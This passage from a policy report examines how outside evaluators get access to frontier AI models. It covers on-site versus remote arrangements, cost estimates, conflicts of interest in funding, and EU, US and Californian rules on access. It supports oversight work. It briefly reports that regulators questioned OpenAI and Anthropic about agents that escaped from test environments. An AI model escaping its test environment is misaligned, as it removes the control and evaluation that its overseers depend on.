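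METR's record gives some reason for confidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR publicly rejected the company's evidence and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had better evidence from other sources. An evaluator that wanted to please its host could have reported only the agreement. But METR showed restraint in the four-company pilot, which shows that an evaluator can soften a report even when it takes no money from the companies it studies.

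Working on site makes this pressure worse. Embedded evaluators depend on the company for laptops, answers to their questions and permission to enter the building. They also eat lunch with the people whose work they judge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which deal better with later job offers than with the goodwill that builds through daily contact. Rotating the evaluators would weaken personal ties, but it would also lose some of the knowledge that makes long stays useful.

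A separate off-site team could check the embedded team's results. It can test the public model from ordinary accounts without the host's goodwill and publish findings that contradict the embedded team's. Models that the company uses only internally cannot be checked this way, so the only outsiders who can evaluate them are those who depend most on the host.

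## Money, staff and time

Every evaluation takes computing power, staff time from both the evaluators and the developer, security equipment, and calendar time. The access arrangement affects the total cost and which party has to provide the money and staff. For example, using a separate off-site team to check the embedded team means funding a second payroll.

### Who bears each cost

| Cost | Remote access by API | Sealed room | Secure enclave | Embedded team |
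|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Developer if it gives free credits, otherwise evaluator | Developer, which has to set chips aside | Whoever owns or rents the protected servers | Developer |
| Evaluators' time | Evaluator, or developer if it pays a fee | The same, plus travel | The same, plus time spent writing tests in advance | The same for months, plus travel or relocation |
| Developer's time | Preparing special versions, answering questions, reviewing the report | Also inspecting files and escorting visitors | Building the interface and approving each program | Vetting people, giving interviews, reviewing redactions |
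| Security equipment | Mostly evaluator, which guards keys and transcripts | Owner of the room | Owner of the servers | Developer, which supplies laptops and desks |
| Calendar time | Usually the last days before a release | Extra days for every correction | Extra time to agree on every new program | Months, alongside normal development |

A developer can reuse some of its work for remote evaluators. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a setup guide written for outside assessors in general, which OpenAI can use again. The version of the model without safeguards and the legal review of METR's text were specific to that model.

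On-site work takes more of the developer's time per visitor. OpenAI's staff have to approve interviewees. Under a process the company mentioned to NPR, they also have to handle requests for statements about things assessors learn informally.

Remote evaluators need their own security staff and procedures. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, and its researchers refer to unreleased models only by codename. METR also worked with security consultants to investigate the two incidents it had in 2026. An evaluator needs such measures regardless of how many models it tests each year, so the burden is greatest for small organisations.

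### Known figures and missing ones

Prices for several important items are missing:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| METR, commitments raised in the six months to August 2026 | About $71 million |
| METR, staff | At least 27 technical and 6 operations staff; total missing |
| UK AI Security Institute, budget and headcount | Missing |
| AI agents' analysis in the Hugging Face investigation | About $400,000 in API credits |
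| Computing for a complete pre-release agent evaluation in 2026 | Missing |
| Building and running a sealed room for a frontier model | Missing |

The $71 million figure comes from METR's *Updates*, and the staff numbers are based on the people METR lists on its website. That sum is large for this field. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, expected its 2025 grants for evaluation work to range from $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years.

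METR probably spends much of its money on pay. Its *Careers* page describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" but gives no amounts. If one person costs $2,000 per working day, including overheads, or $460,000 for a year of 230 days, a six-person embedded team would cost $2.76 million a year. With $71 million, METR could keep such a team at each of five companies for about five years, if it did nothing else and paid for no computing. The largest grant in Open Philanthropy's typical range would not quite pay for one team for two years.

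The Hugging Face investigation suggests that computing can cost more than staff. If each of the three investigators spent 20 working days on the case, their time would have cost $120,000 at the same assumed rate, less than a third of the $400,000 in credits. A budget for such work also has to include time for people to check the agents' outputs, which Greenblatt, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, described as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

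### Days before a release

Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The evaluators and tests differed, so the two cases don't establish a trend. This report has no figure for how many days METR had to test GPT-5.6 Sol.

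In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run existing tests and try basic attacks. Charnock and colleagues explain that the evaluator usually has no time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed. More time allows all of this, but the developer has to supervise the work for longer. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the results no longer describe the version on sale.

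The most expensive part of a longer evaluation for the developer may be the delay to its product. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 million a day (an assumed figure), delaying its release by ten more business days, or two weeks, would cost $14 million in lost or postponed revenue. That is far more than the cost of four evaluators, whether they work on-site or remotely. A developer can avoid much of the delay by letting evaluators test checkpoints during training. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) favours periodically assessing a whole company over assessing one model at its public release, describing the former as much more promising for risks from misalignment.

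Embedded evaluators avoid the rush before a release, but the arrangements take time to negotiate. Anthropic's chief executive committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and the company announced the METR team 33 days later, according to the dates in Clubic. OpenAI's chief executive made his pledge the same day, and the company signed its agreements 65 days later, on 16 November, according to thezvi. Transluce's assessment under those agreements lasts six weeks, less than the time between the pledge and the signing. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027 and should be able to reuse some of the preparation.

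### A two-week evaluation, priced twice

Suppose four people evaluate an unreleased model for ten working days, first over an API and then on the developer's premises. They run the same tests both times. Apart from the team size and the duration, every number below is an assumption.

| Item | Assumption | By API | On the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' time | 40 person-days at $2,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
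| Computing | Same number of queries, at list price | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Preparing the model, answering questions, reviewing the report | 10 developer person-days at $2,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Vetting visitors, setting up accounts, arranging interviews | 10 developer person-days at $2,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Escort | One employee for 10 days at $2,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Travel | $1,200 fare and 12 nights at $400 for each evaluator | $0 | $24,000 |
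| Company laptops | Share of the purchase price | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | | **$200,000** | **$265,000** |

If the developer provides computing for free and the evaluators pay for their own travel, the evaluators' share rises from $80,000 to $104,000 and the developer's from $120,000 to $161,000. The developer's extra staff time accounts for $40,000 of the combined $65,000 increase. Without an escort, the combined increase falls to $45,000.

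The cost comparison depends most on the assumption that evaluators work equally fast in both places. Each working day on site costs $11,600 for the four evaluators, their escort and their hotel rooms. If inspections and unfamiliar software stretch the visit from 10 days to 15, it will cost $123,000 more than the API evaluation. Evaluators may work faster on site because they can talk to engineers directly, but they would have to finish in about four and a half days for the visit to cost no more than the API evaluation.

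Security costs could narrow the difference. If an evaluator has to hire a security specialist at $460,000 a year to work remotely, and runs ten evaluations a year, each one costs another $46,000 and the difference falls to $19,000. This is the most favourable case for working on site, because an evaluator with any secrets would probably need the specialist anyway.

As computing costs rise, working on site adds a smaller percentage to the total cost. Replacing the assumed $100,000 for computing with the $400,000 spent on the Hugging Face investigation brings the totals to $500,000 for remote work and $565,000 for on-site work. Working on site then costs 13% more, instead of about a third more.

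An air-gapped room adds the cost of reserving chips day and night, even when evaluators aren't using them, and the cost of the room itself. Sixteen chips, enough to hold the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, would cost about $16,000 for two weeks at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Running 20 copies of the model at once, to test many agents in parallel, would cost about $323,000. At an assumed $500,000 a year for construction, guards and maintenance, the room adds $50,000 to each evaluation if ten teams use it in a year, and $500,000 if only one does. Sharing a room between developers would therefore save more than furnishing it cheaply, though each developer would have to trust the room's security.

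### Many evaluators and many countries

The costs of presence recur with every new team, because the developer has to vet its members, find them desks and answer their questions. A remote interface costs more to build, but later evaluators can use it too. Suppose an interface for a special permission, such as fine-tuning an unreleased model, takes 60 developer days to build and 2 more for each evaluator who uses it. Hosting an evaluator on site takes 20 extra developer days, as in the worked example. For n evaluators, remote access takes less of the developer's time when

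60 + 2n < 20n,

which is true from the fourth evaluator onwards. With only one or two evaluators, a developer has some reason to invite them in. If it has to rebuild the interface for every new model, the comparison starts again each time. A common interface across models and companies would be worth much more than one built for a single test. METR has helped on the evaluators' side by releasing Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale in the cloud, which at least one government unit uses.

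Charnock and colleagues suggest two ways to save the developer's time under either arrangement. A standard protocol would shorten negotiations, and with a dedicated liaison, evaluators would not have to find the right employee for each request.

On-site work also ties up evaluators, who are scarce. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a ban on working at two companies at once. If companies adopted it, six-person teams at four companies would need 24 people, nearly as many as the technical staff METR lists. Remote evaluators can test one company's model this month and another's the next. Jacob Krell doubts that six people can cover a laboratory and wants Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. If every company did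 that, the shortage would get worse.

On-site access favours organisations that are near the laboratories or large enough to send staff away for months. A consulting firm can cover for an employee who is away, but a university biologist with a useful test for one kind of pathogen may be unable to leave for two weeks. A foreign institute may also have to arrange visas. If developers offered deep access only on their premises, they would exclude some specialists with expertise they lack and make it harder for foreign governments to form their own view of a model.

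### Why payment by the developer is a problem

Someone has to cover the evaluators' $80,000 in the worked example. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

The developer is the easiest source of funding for an external evaluation. It has the money and wants the results, and if it pays, donors and taxpayers don't have to. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason not to offend its client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small enough to depend heavily on one AI company. They cite research showing that such incentives bias financial auditors' findings in management's favour, even without fraud. Their best-known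 example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

Apollo Research generally asks its clients for a fair market price. It refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, does not accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a client from buying a particular result, but the client can still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time. That threat is strongest when one client provides much of the evaluator's income.

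METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free computing, as it did from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Some companies also give METR free access for research when no evaluation is under way. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, elizabethbarnes acknowledged that this access is a conflicting incentive and said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR's website now rules out donations made by such employees or at their direction, but METR still depends on companies for computing.

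### Other sources of money

**Donations** keep the developer from setting the evaluator's budget, but they are less dependable than fees. The same forum post says that fundraising limits METR's hiring because AI companies pay such high salaries. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding. Only evaluators with generous donors can accept an offer to join those pilots.

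**Government money** already pays for some of this work. UK AISI tests models itself and helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. UK AISI argues that independent evaluators have more legitimacy partly because they can choose which risks to test without a conflict of interest. Government involvement could weaken that advantage, because a government may have its own reasons to favour a domestic company or keep a result secret.

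In a pooled fund, developers would pay into a common budget instead of hiring evaluators one by one. Koivula and Tlaie's historical model is the first TÜV, a German inspection association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. If five AI companies each paid $5 million a year, the $25 million would cover a six-person team at every company, at an assumed $2.76 million per team, and leave $11.2 million for computing at list price, so evaluators would no longer need free credits. The companies could still put pressure on evaluators if they chose which ones the fund hired, so someone else would have to choose. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to pay, agrees that outside assessment cannot grow to the necessary scale without a clear economic model, but does not propose one.

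## What laws, codes and standards count as adequate access

A common fund could pay evaluators, but it couldn't make a developer admit them. In most of the evaluations described so far, the developer could have refused. The European Commission now has a legal right of access, which it can enforce with fines. Other evaluators depend on codes, pledges and private standards, which differ on how much access is enough.

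### The Commission's right of access

Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, allows the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models under the Act. It can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if written information has proved insufficient, or to investigate the large-scale risks that come with the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

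The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for demanding access. In each demand, the Commission must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for an API, "internal access", source code, weights, the servers that host the model, or the ability to change the system's state while using it. It can demand up to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Developers may not impose limits that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which would deal with the low rate limits that slow many private evaluations.

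The Commission's power to demand source code and weights goes further, on paper, than METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which excludes the models' architecture. But the Commission must keep its request appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so it could hardly justify asking for weights to check whether a company had published the right documents.

Neither text specifies whether evaluators work on site or remotely. "Internal access" is undefined and could mean a remote login or a desk at the company's office. If employees can read some material only in a guarded room, employee-level access might require a visit, but neither text expressly lets officials enter a company's premises. The EU's Digital Services Act does let the Commission enter the premises of the largest online platforms.

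The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logs of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This would make it harder for the company to learn what the evaluators suspected, but also harder to notice a stolen login, such as the METR key that a thief used for three weeks. The Commission would therefore have to watch its own accounts closely. Before the powers applied, reporters asked a Commission spokesman how it would secure access to a frontier model. He promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

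The Commission can have outside experts evaluate models on its behalf. It can select them through an open call or public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A developer may submit a reasoned objection to an expert but can't veto the appointment. When judging independence, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. Many of the most experienced evaluators, including Apollo Research and METR, have them, so if the Commission read the rule strictly, it would have few experts left who had tested an unreleased frontier model.

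The Commission also has more say over secrecy than private evaluators, whose contracts usually let the company decide what to redact. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim that a document contains business secrets. It can then reject the claim, or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. But these rules apply to the documents in a case, and neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings.

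### From voluntary offers to formal questions

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to give it access voluntarily. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that it had not gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. The UK institute had already tested Mythos directly.

The AI Office began with written questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then conduct its own evaluation under Article 92.

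On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the Commission could open investigations. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. No evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known.

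A right to inspect model weights is of little use without people who know how to work with them. In July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the EU's safety code called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the Commission would have to change its hiring rules to attract such people, much as the UK institute had done.

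### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code promise to have independent outsiders evaluate a model before it goes on the market. The code defines independence as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company.

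Evaluators must get "adequate access", which includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also get relevant training data, the system prompt, past test results, enough computing power and engineering support. These items span all three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. But the words "as appropriate" let a developer argue that a particular test needs only black-box access.

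The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, although the figure is often quoted as a minimum. A ten-day evaluation, like METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, would therefore not automatically fall short.

The security terms mostly concern weights. Anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that control access to them, must pass a background check. The developer must keep a register of everywhere it stores the weights, limit how fast data can leave through interfaces that reach them, and use secure enclaves "as appropriate". It must adequately protect the weights against attackers including a group of about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to €1 million, a standard close to RAND's level 3. A developer that sent weights to an evaluator would therefore have to register the copy and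 make sure the evaluator could guard it.

Two exceptions weaken the promise of external evaluation:

- **The model is no riskier than an earlier one.** The developer needs to know the earlier model well, find no materially different risks, and show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. A company's new flagship would rarely qualify.
- **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** A public call that stays open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. If nobody suitable can do the work, the company may go ahead, but it has to take the missing evaluation into account when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

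Qualified evaluators are so few that a company could search honestly and still need the second exception. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the AI Act obliges companies to use external experts for very capable models, but the Code allows exceptions to that obligation.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This list does not include activations or weights. The developer chooses how to provide access, and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code lists the options as "an API, on-premise access (including transport), access via Signatory-provided hardware", or publishing the weights. "Transport" presumably covers evaluators' travel, which would help small organisations that could not otherwise afford to visit.

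In return, a signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings unless there are exceptional circumstances, such as when publication would make the risk materially worse.

The Code's ban on storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission applies only before release. After release, a signatory may keep and study the results to assess and reduce risk, but it still needs permission to train on the test runs. A company that keeps all traffic for 30 days, as Anthropic does for its most capable models, would therefore have to get permission from pre-release evaluators or exempt their accounts from this retention.

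How strict these access requirements are depends on who interprets "adequate" and "appropriate". According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could settle, for example, when a developer may withhold activations.

### American pledges and Californian proposals

The main federal arrangements in the United States, including CAISI's testing agreements, are voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 does not specify the depth of access or where evaluators work. The classified testing programme does set a period of up to 30 days, about as long as the Code's 20 business days.

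California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company can comply by reporting that none did. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers. A register can help a company find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't give the auditor a right to see a model.

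### Assurance levels and industry practice

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit should provide. They recommend the lowest, AAL-1, for frontier AI generally and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, auditors would take even less for granted.

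An assurance level is different from an access level, since even full use of a model's weights provides little assurance about the company's decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the assurance they are meant to provide.

The proposal treats on-site work as one way to protect particular secrets. For example, a few members of the audit team could read certain documents on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, while their colleagues worked elsewhere. If material were too sensitive to share even this way, an AI system could summarize it for the auditors. This is risky because they could not check the summary against the original documents.

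Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government would have to approve the nonprofit's standards. Governments could make audits a condition of selling AI to the state, in which case a developer could still refuse an audit but would lose the contract.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, takes a more cautious position. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to support their internal tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. That wording leaves a developer free to decide that its own tests are enough.

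### Where the terms conflict

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Deepest access | Where evaluators work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 92 and its regulation | Developers covered by the AI Act | Weights, source code and employee-level access | Not fixed | Commission |
| Code of Practice, before release | Signatories | Activations and gradients, "as appropriate" | Not fixed | Developer, subject to supervision by the AI Office |
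| Code of Practice, after release | Signatories | Chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards | API, company premises, company hardware, or anywhere if the weights are public | Developer, subject to supervision by the AI Office |
| White House accord | Nobody legally | Not fixed | Not fixed | Developer |
| AI Assurance Levels | Nobody legally | Rises with the level | On site for some secrets | Developer and auditor, by agreement |

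The sharpest disagreement is over who has to justify the depth of access. The Frontier Model Forum's minimum-information rule requires an evaluator who wants activations to explain why, while Apollo Research's rule of equal access with internal testers requires the company to justify a refusal. The Code's wording is compatible with both rules. Apollo's rule works better when nobody yet knows what is wrong with a model, because evaluators often cannot say in advance what they will find in the activations.

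The standards also differ on which evaluators are independent enough. Anthropic can hire Accenture under its own arrangements, but the business ties between them could count as dependence under the Code, and the evaluators' public letter opposes embedding firms with such ties. A strict reader might also call METR's use of free computing operational dependence, but disqualifying METR for this would make little sense because the Code obliges developers to provide computing for evaluations.

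The gap is larger for models that a company uses only internally. The Code requires a full risk assessment, including external evaluation, at least before a model goes on the market. During development, a signatory may use lighter tests that need not involve outsiders. This falls short of Apollo Research's call for external tests throughout training and of Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audits cover internal use. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 itself doesn't mention timing. A company might also dispute whether the Act covers a model it has never put on the market.

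None of these instruments sets a general preference for on-site over remote access. A developer could comply with the Code by offering every evaluator an API that supported the tests they needed to run, or by requiring them all to come to its offices. The Commission's rule against constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation" would also be a useful test for private arrangements, because it covers both an API that hides activations and a company laptop that cannot run the evaluator's software.
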